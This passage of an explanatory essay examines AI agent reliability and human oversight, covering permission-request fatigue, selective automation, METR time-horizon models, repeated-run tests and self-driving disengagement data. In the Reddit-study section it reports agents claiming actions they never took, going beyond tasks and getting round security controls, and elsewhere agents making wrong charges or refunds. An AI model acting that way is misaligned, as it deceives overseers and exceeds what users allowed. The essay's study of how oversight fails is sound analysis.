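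Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check. The testers also had little of their own to lose in a test environment, so people protecting their own files might do better. But low stakes can't easily explain a fall from 17% to 5% within a session, because the stakes were the same throughout.

Sometimes the checker lacks the information to do better. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

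Evidence from ordinary work is harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written changes to open-source software, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Over roughly the same period, the approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects fell.

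This looks like complacency, and Yu and colleagues lean towards that explanation. But they didn't measure the code's quality, and all four main agents received updates during the study. If the code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it and would have had less to comment on. Self-reports support the complacency explanation somewhat better. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and skipping review when they were short of time.

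Some forms of human oversight do work. In Anthropic's usage data, people approve 97% of requests to run a single command, but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting a task. People may reject a plan as a matter of taste, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch errors, but it does suggest that they still read what they are asked to approve when they can judge it and aren't asked every minute. A company that wants a person in the loop may get more from having that person decide once which suppliers to pay this week than from having them approve 1,000 separate payments.

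### Selective automation

In *selective automation*, a company lets the AI decide the cases it is confident about and sends only the rest to people. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) compared this with the more familiar arrangement in which a person sees the AI's prediction and makes every decision.

Their task was to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access, which gave each statement a probability of being true. The participants were a broadly representative group of American adults, who could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. In a first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each with the AI's probability in view. Agarwal and colleagues used the results to work out which arrangements ought to do best. In the second stage, 2,000 new participants tried five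 arrangements, with eight statements allotted to each:

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's prediction | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's prediction | 72.3% |
| People, with only a rough three-level version of the prediction | 72.5% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its prediction | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its prediction | 74.9% |

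The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. Showing people its prediction helped them, but they still did slightly worse than if they had copied it. Selective automation did better than either people or the AI alone. Showing people the prediction as well added 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

There are two reasons for this. First, when the AI was confident, its prediction was informative, but people were overconfident and overrode it too often. Of the statements that first-stage participants rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Automating the cases where the AI was confident prevented these overrides. Second, in the cases left for people, the AI put the probability between about one third and two thirds, which tells a person very little. When it put the probability at exactly 50%, people were right 62% of the time by drawing on their own knowledge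 and searches.

People in the experiment did become complacent when the AI was sure, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 50%. But Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this did only modest harm to the quality of people's own judgements. The larger problem was that people deferred to the AI too little. These were amateurs who were shown a numerical probability, so the findings may not apply to a programmer facing the fiftieth permission request of the day.

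The AI could also act alone at far below 99.9% reliability. When its prediction was shown on the remaining cases, the best policy let it decide whenever it put the probability of truth below 33% or above 69%. That makes sense when every mistake is equally serious and the alternative is a person who is right less than two thirds of the time on the doubtful cases. If an undetected error costs 10,000, the cut-off should be far higher, and few cases might pass it.

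Agarwal and colleagues also used their existing human results to estimate the effect of using GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. With web access, Sol alone got 86.4% of statements right. The best policy would still send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points. If people made every decision with Sol's prediction in view, accuracy would fall to 83%, so on this task, at least, requiring a human decision would now introduce more errors than it removed.

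### What the AI has to know about itself

Selective automation works only if the AI's confidence scores show which of its answers are likely to be wrong. The scores must be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the statements it rates at 80% are true. GPT-4o's raw scores were not calibrated well enough, so Agarwal and colleagues sorted them into 200 bands and replaced each score with the share of statements in its band that were true. This correction requires a set of cases with known answers.

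Besides being calibrated, the AI's confidence has to distinguish likely errors from the rest, a property that researchers score separately. About 65% of the statements were true, so an AI that gave every statement a probability of 65% would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which ones to pass on.

A human check works better when the system marks the drafts it is unsure of and most of its errors are among them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a payment system gets 97% of 1,000 drafts right and marks 100 as doubtful, including 27 of the 30 errors. The other 900 payments go out unchecked with three errors, a reliability of 99.67%. The clerk reads only the 100 marked drafts, and more than a quarter of them are wrong, so errors are no longer rare. If the clerk catches 90% of those errors, about three get through, for a total of about six bad payments. If the clerk instead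 read all 1,000 drafts and caught 70% of the errors, nine would get through.

The remaining risk is the error the AI is confident about. The AI may assign high confidence to a forged invoice with a perfect letterhead and a plausible amount, and then nobody reads it. Confidence scores that were accurate on last year's invoices can also become inaccurate when the invoices change. The company therefore has to keep checking a random sample of the payments the AI was confident about, both to find such errors and to learn whether the confidence scores are still accurate.

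### How people supervise agents in practice

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had built AI agents and surveyed many more. Some of the teams used a second model to score the agent's answers, sent the low-scoring ones to experts and had people check a random sample of the rest. One of these agents helps clinicians get approval from insurers.

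Of the 60 deployed or pilot systems in the survey whose developers answered the question, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 had their agents follow a sequence of tasks that people had set in advance. Several teams also limited the harm an agent could do. One agent that investigates faults in running systems can write a report for an engineer but cannot change anything itself. These teams were reducing *L* as well as relying on *d*.

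The researchers recruited respondents largely through their own professional networks and events, and the survey closed in October 2025. The number of steps also measures how often a person has a chance to catch an error, not how often they catch one.

At least in programming, people have since come to rely less on approving each action an AI takes. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission requests switched off, and about half of the active users of its command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. In August, Anthropic made an automatic check the default for most individual and team subscribers, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. This is unsupervised autonomy because a person no longer approves each action, although a machine still does some checking.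 Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

According to figures Anthropic published in February 2026, as summarised on jc-aiwiki, experienced users approved everything automatically in more than 40% of sessions, compared with 20% for new users. But they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have replaced approving each step with watching and intervening, which can work well if problems are visible and actions can be undone.

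A person checking an agent's work may not notice that something went wrong. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, sorted the complaints in 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents into 23 types of failure. These are failures of conduct, such as going beyond the task or ignoring an instruction, and not just of ability. In about a tenth of the failures, the agent reported doing something it had not done, which a check that relies on the agent's own summary would miss.

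Mittal and colleagues then had 73 experienced users each read descriptions of five types of failure and rate how serious they were and how easy to notice. Types rated as more serious also tended to be rated as harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing. Getting round a security control was rated the most serious. Needless requests for permission, which are easy to notice, were among the least serious. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type, and they gave impressions rather than catching real errors. People may also assume that failures they cannot see are serious. Those who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than those who had only read about it and thought it plausible.

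If the pattern is real, an average catch rate overstates how much of the loss a checker prevents. Suppose that 80% of an agent's errors cost 100 each and the checker catches 90% of them, while the other 20% cost 10,000 each and the checker catches 30%. The checker catches 78% of all errors but prevents only 32% of the loss. A company that tests its checkers by planting errors should therefore include expensive ones, such as a changed bank account, as well as minor ones, such as a misspelt supplier name.

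## Long tasks and what agent tests show

In a long task, one mistake can spoil everything that follows it, whereas a mistake in one of the company's 1,000 invoices affects only that payment. Suppose an AI agent reconciles a year of supplier accounts in 100 steps, and an uncorrected mistake at any step makes the final balance wrong. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the agent gets the balance right with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. To get it right 99% of the time, the agent needs 99.99% reliability at every step.

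If a job has *n* steps and an acceptable overall failure rate of *q*, each step can fail at a rate of only about *q*/*n*. A job ten times as long therefore needs one more nine of reliability at each step. An agent can do well in a short trial and still fail most week-long jobs of the same kind.

### What recovery from errors changes

This arithmetic treats every error as final. People make mistakes throughout long jobs and still finish them, because they notice many of the mistakes and go back. If an agent repairs a fraction *g* of its own errors, the failure rate per step falls from *e* to *e*(1 − *g*). For 100 steps with an error rate of 1% each, the effect is large:

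| Share of errors the agent repairs | Chance that the whole job succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

An agent that repairs 99% of its errors adds two nines to the reliability of each step, for example from 90% to 99.9%. A clerk who caught and fixed 99% of the errors would add the same amount. An agent can therefore finish a long job reliably even if its individual steps are mediocre, as long as it has a good way to check them. Software tests often provide such a check, and so does a bank statement that the running balance has to match.

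But an agent can't take back a payment it has already sent to a forger. Whatever caused a mistake may also keep the agent from noticing it. An agent that misread a tax rule at step 30 will probably misread it again when it reviews its work.

Agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models adapted markedly better after a mistake, while earlier ones tended to repeat the action that had failed. This is a qualitative judgement from a few dozen transcripts, and it doesn't give a value for *g*.

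### A half-life for AI agents

METR gives agents software tasks of different lengths and estimates each agent's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes with a stated probability, measured in human working time. An agent with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. The agent usually finishes much sooner, so the figure does not mean that it can work alone for 16 hours.

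Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's results. An agent might fail at a constant rate for each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate would then decay with task length as a radioactive substance decays with time, and its 50% horizon, *T*, would be its half-life. The chance of completing a task of length *t* would be

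0.5^(*t*/*T*).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of doing Monday's work correctly has a 25% chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any other success rate *s*:

*T* × ln(*s*)/ln(0.5).

The multiplier applied to the 50% horizon is 0.32 for an 80% success rate and about one seventieth for 99%. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours and a 99% horizon of 14 minutes. Its 99.9% horizon would be 83 seconds, and each additional nine in the success rate would divide the horizon by ten.

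From this, Ord also calculated that if horizons double every seven months, as they had up to early 2025, agents would reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about four years after reaching 50%, and each further nine would take about two more years. This resembles Karpathy's march of nines, but Ord derived it from test results and a model of failure.

### Objections to the half-life model

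Ord presented a constant failure rate as a rough starting point, and it fits people badly. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would succeed about 6% of the time on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. People may be better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes. But Ord pointed out that the human results also combine people of different ability, and the better ones would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

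The model also seems to overestimate agents' success on short tasks. It predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, whereas METR's original paper found it to be only a sixth to a quarter as long.

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, was persuaded by a new analysis that fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying lifetimes. It adds one parameter, κ, to the half-life formula:

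0.5^((*t*/*T*)^κ).

The failure rate is constant when κ = 1 and falls as the task goes on when κ is below 1. The estimates for AI agents were all below 1, clustered around 0.6, and changed little as models improved. The estimate for people was about 0.37. If these estimates are right, agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, but worse on short ones.

That may still be the wrong explanation, because a curve drawn across many tasks cannot show how the failure rate changes within one task. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 73% on one-hour tasks and 25% on 16-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate that gave 73% at one hour would give less than 1% at 16 hours. The failure rate therefore seems to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant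 within every task, because nearly all the successes at 16 hours come from the tasks with the longer half-life.

Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curve, however accurately it is measured, cannot rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Running the same task more than once provides some of the missing information, because two runs agree more often if tasks differ in difficulty than if failure is a matter of luck. Zhao notes that 83% of sets of repeated runs in METR's data were unanimous, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

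Using these repeated runs, Zhao found no evidence that failure rates fall as a task progresses and, for several leading models, some evidence that they rise. The result relies on several assumptions. One of them, that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps on their own, failed when Zhao tested it separately.

The test gave a model a starting number and two lists. At each step, the model had to multiply the current number by an entry from one list and add an entry from the other. The first 24 steps of a 48-step task were identical to a 24-step task. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got those 24 steps right in 87% of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 72% when another 24 followed. The accuracy of a second open model, gpt-oss-20b, fell 31.5 percentage points between 48 and 96 steps. Longer lists in the prompt accounted for most of the drop for Qwen3-8B and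 about half of it for gpt-oss-20b.

These are small models doing arithmetic, but a similar pattern appears in harder work. *AI's Reliability Gap*, an essay that collects recent test results, reports that Claude Opus 4.5's success rate on the LOCA-Bench test fell from 96% to 14.7% as the material it had to keep track of grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens (short fragments of text). If longer jobs make each step harder, a model that gets 99.99% of steps right in a short trial will not reach 99% success on 100-step jobs.

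The test also suggests a partial remedy. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to roughly that of a short task. A company could similarly split the reconciliation into months and have a clerk confirm each month's closing balance before the agent starts the next.

The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

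### How METR estimates time horizons

METR's own curve makes no claim about what happens within a task. For each agent, METR fits the formula

success rate = 1/(1 + (*t*/*T*)^β),

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *T* is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. It chooses the values of *T* and β that make the agent's observed successes and failures most likely. The 80% horizon is then *T* × (1/4)^(1/β). As a METR analysis of March 2026 explains, the task set has about 230 tasks, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. Agents typically attempt each one eight times. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. For the others, it relies on estimates.

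The choice of curve makes little difference around the 50% horizon, but a great deal at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the three formulas give:

| Success rate | Half-life model | Weibull curve, κ = 0.6 | METR's curve, if the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds | 4.6 minutes |
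| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 1 second | 19 seconds |

The Weibull curve and METR's curve fitted METR's actual data about equally well, but the Weibull curve gave a 99% horizon one twentieth as long. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain" for this reason. No number in the bottom two rows is reliable enough for choosing which tasks to leave to an agent.

Even the 50% and 80% figures are rough. In the March analysis, Claude Opus 4.6, then METR's top-scoring model, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of a little over an hour. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% figure. Removing the publicly available tasks cut the 50% horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes.

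The curve can also respond strangely to new results. METR tried changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This should only have improved its score, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. The curve has two parameters to fit the whole range of tasks, so a few failures on easy tasks flatten all of it, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore not an independent measurement of reliability.

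Human completion times add further uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for people's failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28 to 47%. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

By May 2026, METR's task set could no longer reliably measure the best models. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, it published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new round includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving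 exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement.

### Human reliability as the yardstick

Another objection is that the 50%, 80% and 99% thresholds are arbitrary. People fail at long tasks too, so it might be better to ask how long a task can be before the AI becomes less reliable than a person. This comparison suits tasks where an error is very expensive, because an unsupervised AI is worth using for them once it fails no more often than the person it replaces.

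One critic of METR's use of fixed success rates instead calculated the task length at which AI and people are equally reliable. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, compared with 98 minutes for METR's human testers, and it was more reliable than they were on tasks of up to about four and a half hours. By this measure, horizons were doubling every 1.9 months instead of every seven.

For Claude Opus 4.5, the same calculation gave a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The critic did not take this literally, because the model's curve had become almost parallel to the human one and a tiny change in either could greatly move the point where they cross. On the human curve, people's success rate on 16-hour tasks is only 22%. If that rate were 50%, the horizon for Opus 4.5 would be 36 minutes.

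A METR note of January 2026 says that its human testers often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, and that top engineers would have been faster. The proposed standard is probably right for a company replacing an employee, but METR's data on people are too weak to support it, so the company would have to measure its own clerks' error rate.

### How many tests high reliability takes

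In its January note, METR says that some tasks, where reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify, are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. METR also says it cannot fit time horizons at 99% without a much larger and better set of tasks.

Suppose an agent fails at a true rate of *q*. The probability that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *q*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *q*, a tester needs enough trials that an agent failing at rate *q* would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

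(1 − *q*)^*n* ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *q*). For small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, so *n* is about 3/*q*, the figure that Lijo gives. Showing that a failure rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. For the same reason, proving a self-driving car safe takes a very large number of miles.

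An agent has to be considerably better than the target to have a good chance of passing. One that fails on average once in 1,000 tasks has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure, while one that fails once in 10,000 has a 74% chance. If the agent fails once during the test, the number of trials needed rises from about 3,000 to about 4,700.

METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, but its whole set has about 230. Repeating a small set many times would not be enough, because runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome. Attempting 30 tasks ten times each would reveal little about the unusual tasks that the agent would fail in real use.

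The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 1% of them were broken or unfairly marked, even a perfect agent would fail about three in 300. METR points out that if faults capped scores at 98%, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

Testing reliability on long tasks takes a lot of human work. If a test of 99% reliability uses 300 tasks of 16 hours each, having a person do each task once would take 4,800 hours of skilled work, or well over two years for one person. Testing for 99.9% would take ten times as much. Developers are therefore likely to demonstrate high reliability first on short tasks that people do in large numbers, where ordinary work supplies thousands of checked cases.

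### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Most agent tests report how often one attempt succeeds. Two other measures describe what happens over several attempts. The first, *pass@k*, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all *k* do. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

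and

pass^k = *p*^*k*.

If an agent's success rate *p* is 80%, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds (pass@4) is 99.8%, and the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is 41%. A programmer who can run four attempts and keep whichever passes the tests will almost always get a working result, but a company that needs the agent to handle the same kind of request correctly four times in a row will usually see at least one failure.

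These figures assume that every task is equally hard. If the agent always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, both measures equal 80% for any number of attempts. Real agents fall in between. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and gave mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites an estimate that tasks must be about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter for agents to have an even chance of succeeding on all of four attempts than on a single attempt. If the half-life model held with the same rate on every task, they would have to be four times shorter.

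This makes one quotable result look doubtful. TaxBench tests AI on tax work using questions and documents from real clients. *AI's Reliability Gap* reports that the best model, GPT-5.5 Pro, succeeded about 78% of the time on a single attempt and about 29% of the time on all five attempts. But 0.78 to the fifth power is also about 29%. A measured result would match that figure only if all the questions were about equally hard for the model, which is unlikely in a test that mixes simple tax facts with long calculations.

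An agent can succeed on repeated attempts much more often when tasks vary in difficulty than when they are all equally hard. In the essay's figures for τ-bench Banking, a customer-support test, GPT-5.5 succeeded about 37% of the time on one attempt and about 21% of the time on all four attempts. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been below 2%.

The 29% for TaxBench was therefore probably calculated from the 78%. If so, it is a lower bound, because differences in difficulty between questions can only raise the share that a model gets right every time. The true figure could be anywhere from 29% to 78%. Where it falls matters to a tax adviser, because if it is close to 78%, the adviser could learn which questions to handle without the model.

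### Fifteen agents under repeated tests

The Princeton study *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* is the broadest attempt to measure reliability separately from ability. The researchers tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds and booking changes. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

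Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, changed details such as date formats and field names, and asked the agents to rate their confidence after each task. They grouped the results into four dimensions:

| Dimension | What it covers | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same result, actions and cost | Little improvement |
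| Robustness | Whether performance survives tool faults, new formats and rewording | Already high for faults and formats; modest gains for rewording |
| Predictability | Whether confidence is calibrated and separates successes from failures | Calibration clearly better; separation better on τ-bench, flat or worse on GAIA |
| Safety | How often agents break rules, and how much harm results | Far fewer violations |

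Selective automation depends on that separation as well as on calibration, so the results on GAIA are a poor sign for it.

Violations have become rarer but still occur. *AI's Reliability Gap* reports the study's finding that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 committed medium- or high-severity violations on 6% and 12% of tasks, respectively. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations on τ-bench. For an agent that sends payments, these would be among the expensive errors that make *L* large.

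The study concludes that two years of rapid gains in ability brought only small improvements in reliability. That conclusion depends on measuring reliability independently of how often agents succeed. For a task with success rate *p*, the study's consistency score is (2*p* − 1)². The score is 0 for an agent that succeeds half the time and 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, so an agent that went from failing every task to passing every task would show no change.

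The score helps show whether an agent's failures are predictable. But someone deciding whether to run the agent unsupervised also needs to know how often it will fail, and the newer models fail less often because they are more accurate. If reliability means the probability of doing a task acceptably, it has improved more than the study's headline suggests.

The researchers acknowledge several other limits. The two benchmarks cover a narrow range of agents' work, and each model ran with only one set of supporting software per benchmark, so different software might have produced different results. A language model judged the safety violations and may have made errors. The choice and weighting of the measures are subjective. Where possible, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output, which may have made the agents look more reliable than they are in normal use.

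### Tests that resemble a job

Models score much lower on tests based on whole pieces of professional work. AA-Briefcase uses projects designed by experts in fields such as banking operations and data science. Each project has several linked tasks that draw on shared background about the organisation. According to *AI's Reliability Gap*, the best model at the time, Claude Fable 5, fully met the requirements on only 3% of tasks.

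An agent that completes only 3% of projects may still do much of the work correctly. If a project has 30 requirements and an agent meets each one 89% of the time, it will meet all 30 only about 3% of the time. A reviewer might have three or four things to fix in the draft. For unsupervised use, the 3% figure is more relevant, unless some requirements hardly matter.

The success rate can also depend on how success is defined. In SusVibes, a test of 200 programming tasks, the best combination of model and software produced working code on 72.6% of tasks, but code that was both working and secure on only 29%. A programmer who tried out the finished feature would notice that it didn't work much more easily than they would notice a security flaw.

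Epoch AI, a research group, has tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Staff graded the models' work by the standards they apply to one another. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of the marks.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers the next round, which included newer models. None of the six models tested met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although they are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached the standard for a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre.

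The average mark of 82% measures how much of the work was good, but none of these tasks was completed to an employee's standard, so reliability by that standard was zero. The models might still have saved Epoch's staff time as assistants.

The models tended to rely on their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent that overrates its own work will repair few of its errors, however many chances it has to review them. Automatic tests avoid this problem where they exist, but there is no automatic test for whether a research plan is worth pursuing.

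### Whether the gap is closing

In METR's original paper, the 50% horizon (the length of task that agents complete half the time) doubled every 207 days, and the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. Because these rates are nearly equal, the 80% horizon stays several times shorter than the 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 had an unusually wide gap between the two, about elevenfold, but that figure depends heavily on the choice of curve fitted to the results.

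A company usually cares about tasks of a particular length, though, and the failure rate on those tasks is falling. In the half-life model, every doubling of the horizon roughly halves the failure rate on short tasks. METR has not been able to measure horizons at higher reliability, but it expects them to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%.

If METR is right, we can estimate how long agents will take to go from 50% to 99% reliability on tasks of a given length. This takes about six doublings of the horizon in the half-life model and about ten on the Weibull curve with κ = 0.6. The doubling time could be seven months, as in the original paper, or four, the figure that Newsroom America gives, so the wait is between two and six years. Even 99% is too low for many of the tasks with large losses.

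Results from the newest models are some evidence of faster progress. Between Epoch's October and November rounds, the best Claude model's average rose from 65% to 82%. But the rounds had few tasks, graded by hand, and OpenAI's best model stayed at 65%. The Princeton study used repeated runs, which would show whether the newest models have become more consistent, but it tested no models newer than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

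Progress seems to be faster where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America attributes the gains in programming and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and is scored on each attempt. That method needs a dependable score, and the same automatic check can help an agent find its mistakes while it works. METR's November tests included designing new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful.

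The gap is therefore probably closing for short, checkable tasks, and more slowly, if at all, for long tasks that need judgement. None of these tests is large enough to show that an agent has reached 99.9% reliability on either kind. Three months of checked drafts would be enough to show it for the invoices, but a company that does one 16-hour analysis a week would need almost six years without a failure to show that an agent is even 99% reliable at it.

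## Self-driving cars as the test case

Automated driving is unusual because companies sell it both with and without human supervision, and public agencies count the crashes. At the end of September 2026, Tesla had 1.74 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers and brakes while the driver watches, as 苏 (2026) reported in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*. By February 2026, Waymo's robotaxis were giving more than 400,000 rides a week with nobody in the driver's seat, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control*.

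Private drivers buy driver-assistance software because it can make a long journey less tiring, which is useful even if they sometimes have to correct it. They would be in the car anyway, so supervising the software adds no wage cost. A taxi company has to pay its drivers, so if it installs the software but keeps a *safety driver*, who watches the road and takes over when something goes wrong, it pays the same wage plus the cost of the equipment.

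Suppose, using invented numbers, that a taxi ride earns $20 and costs $12 for the driver and $6 for the car, leaving $2. If self-driving equipment adds $3 to the cost, a robotaxi with a safety driver loses $1 on every ride. Without the safety driver, and with remote staff costing $1 a ride, the company makes $10 a ride. Improving the software so that it needs correcting every 10,000 miles instead of every 10 earns the company nothing extra until it can remove the safety driver.

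Gathering evidence is also more expensive than for the invoices, which a clerk was checking anyway. A robotaxi company pays for every test mile and earns little until testing ends.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, explains them in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). At Level 2, the driver must stay alert and ready to take over. Level 3 cars, which are rare, drive themselves until they signal the person in the driver's seat to take over. A Level 4 car drives itself without supervision, but only under certain conditions, such as within particular cities. A Level 5 car would drive itself anywhere in any conditions, but no such car exists.

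Tesla's supervised software is at Level 2 and Waymo's robotaxis are at Level 4. Level 2 software assists the driver, although the driver can only override a turn of the wheel, not approve it beforehand. Falling vigilance is also a problem at Level 2. IIHS warns that monotony wears down drivers' attention and that many trust the technology too much.

### California's disengagement reports

For years, the best-known measure of self-driving reliability was the *disengagement*, an event in which a test car's automation switches off, or the safety driver overrides it, because of a failure or safety concern. From 2014, California required companies that tested self-driving cars to report these events every year. The last reports under the old system cover December 2024 to November 2025. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a press release from an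 advocacy group, gives these totals for three companies:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Consumer Watchdog called Nuro's testing "unsuccessful" and drew attention to the company because Uber planned to use its technology in robotaxis. A year earlier, Nuro had averaged 2,044 miles per disengagement. A gap as wide as 646 versus 60,682 miles per disengagement probably reflects some real difference, but it's much harder to conclude that Zoox's cars are three times as reliable as Waymo's, or that Nuro's became three times worse in a year.

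The reports cover only testing on California's public roads. They leave out simulation, private roads and tests in other states, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). They also leave out commercial service under a deployment permit, which is the driving that matters most for Waymo's customers. A company that runs a commercial service may use its test cars mainly for new software or unfamiliar streets, where it expects trouble.

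Companies also differ in when their safety drivers step in. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will report more disengagements than a careless one with the same software. The California DMV said the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

A disengagement also doesn't mean that the car would otherwise have crashed. Waymo's test cars had one about every 19,000 miles, while its driverless cars had a crash worth reporting to the police about every 780,000 miles in the IIHS study described below. The years, roads and software differ, but disengagements were about 40 times as frequent as these crashes, which suggests that most of them did not prevent a crash of that kind.

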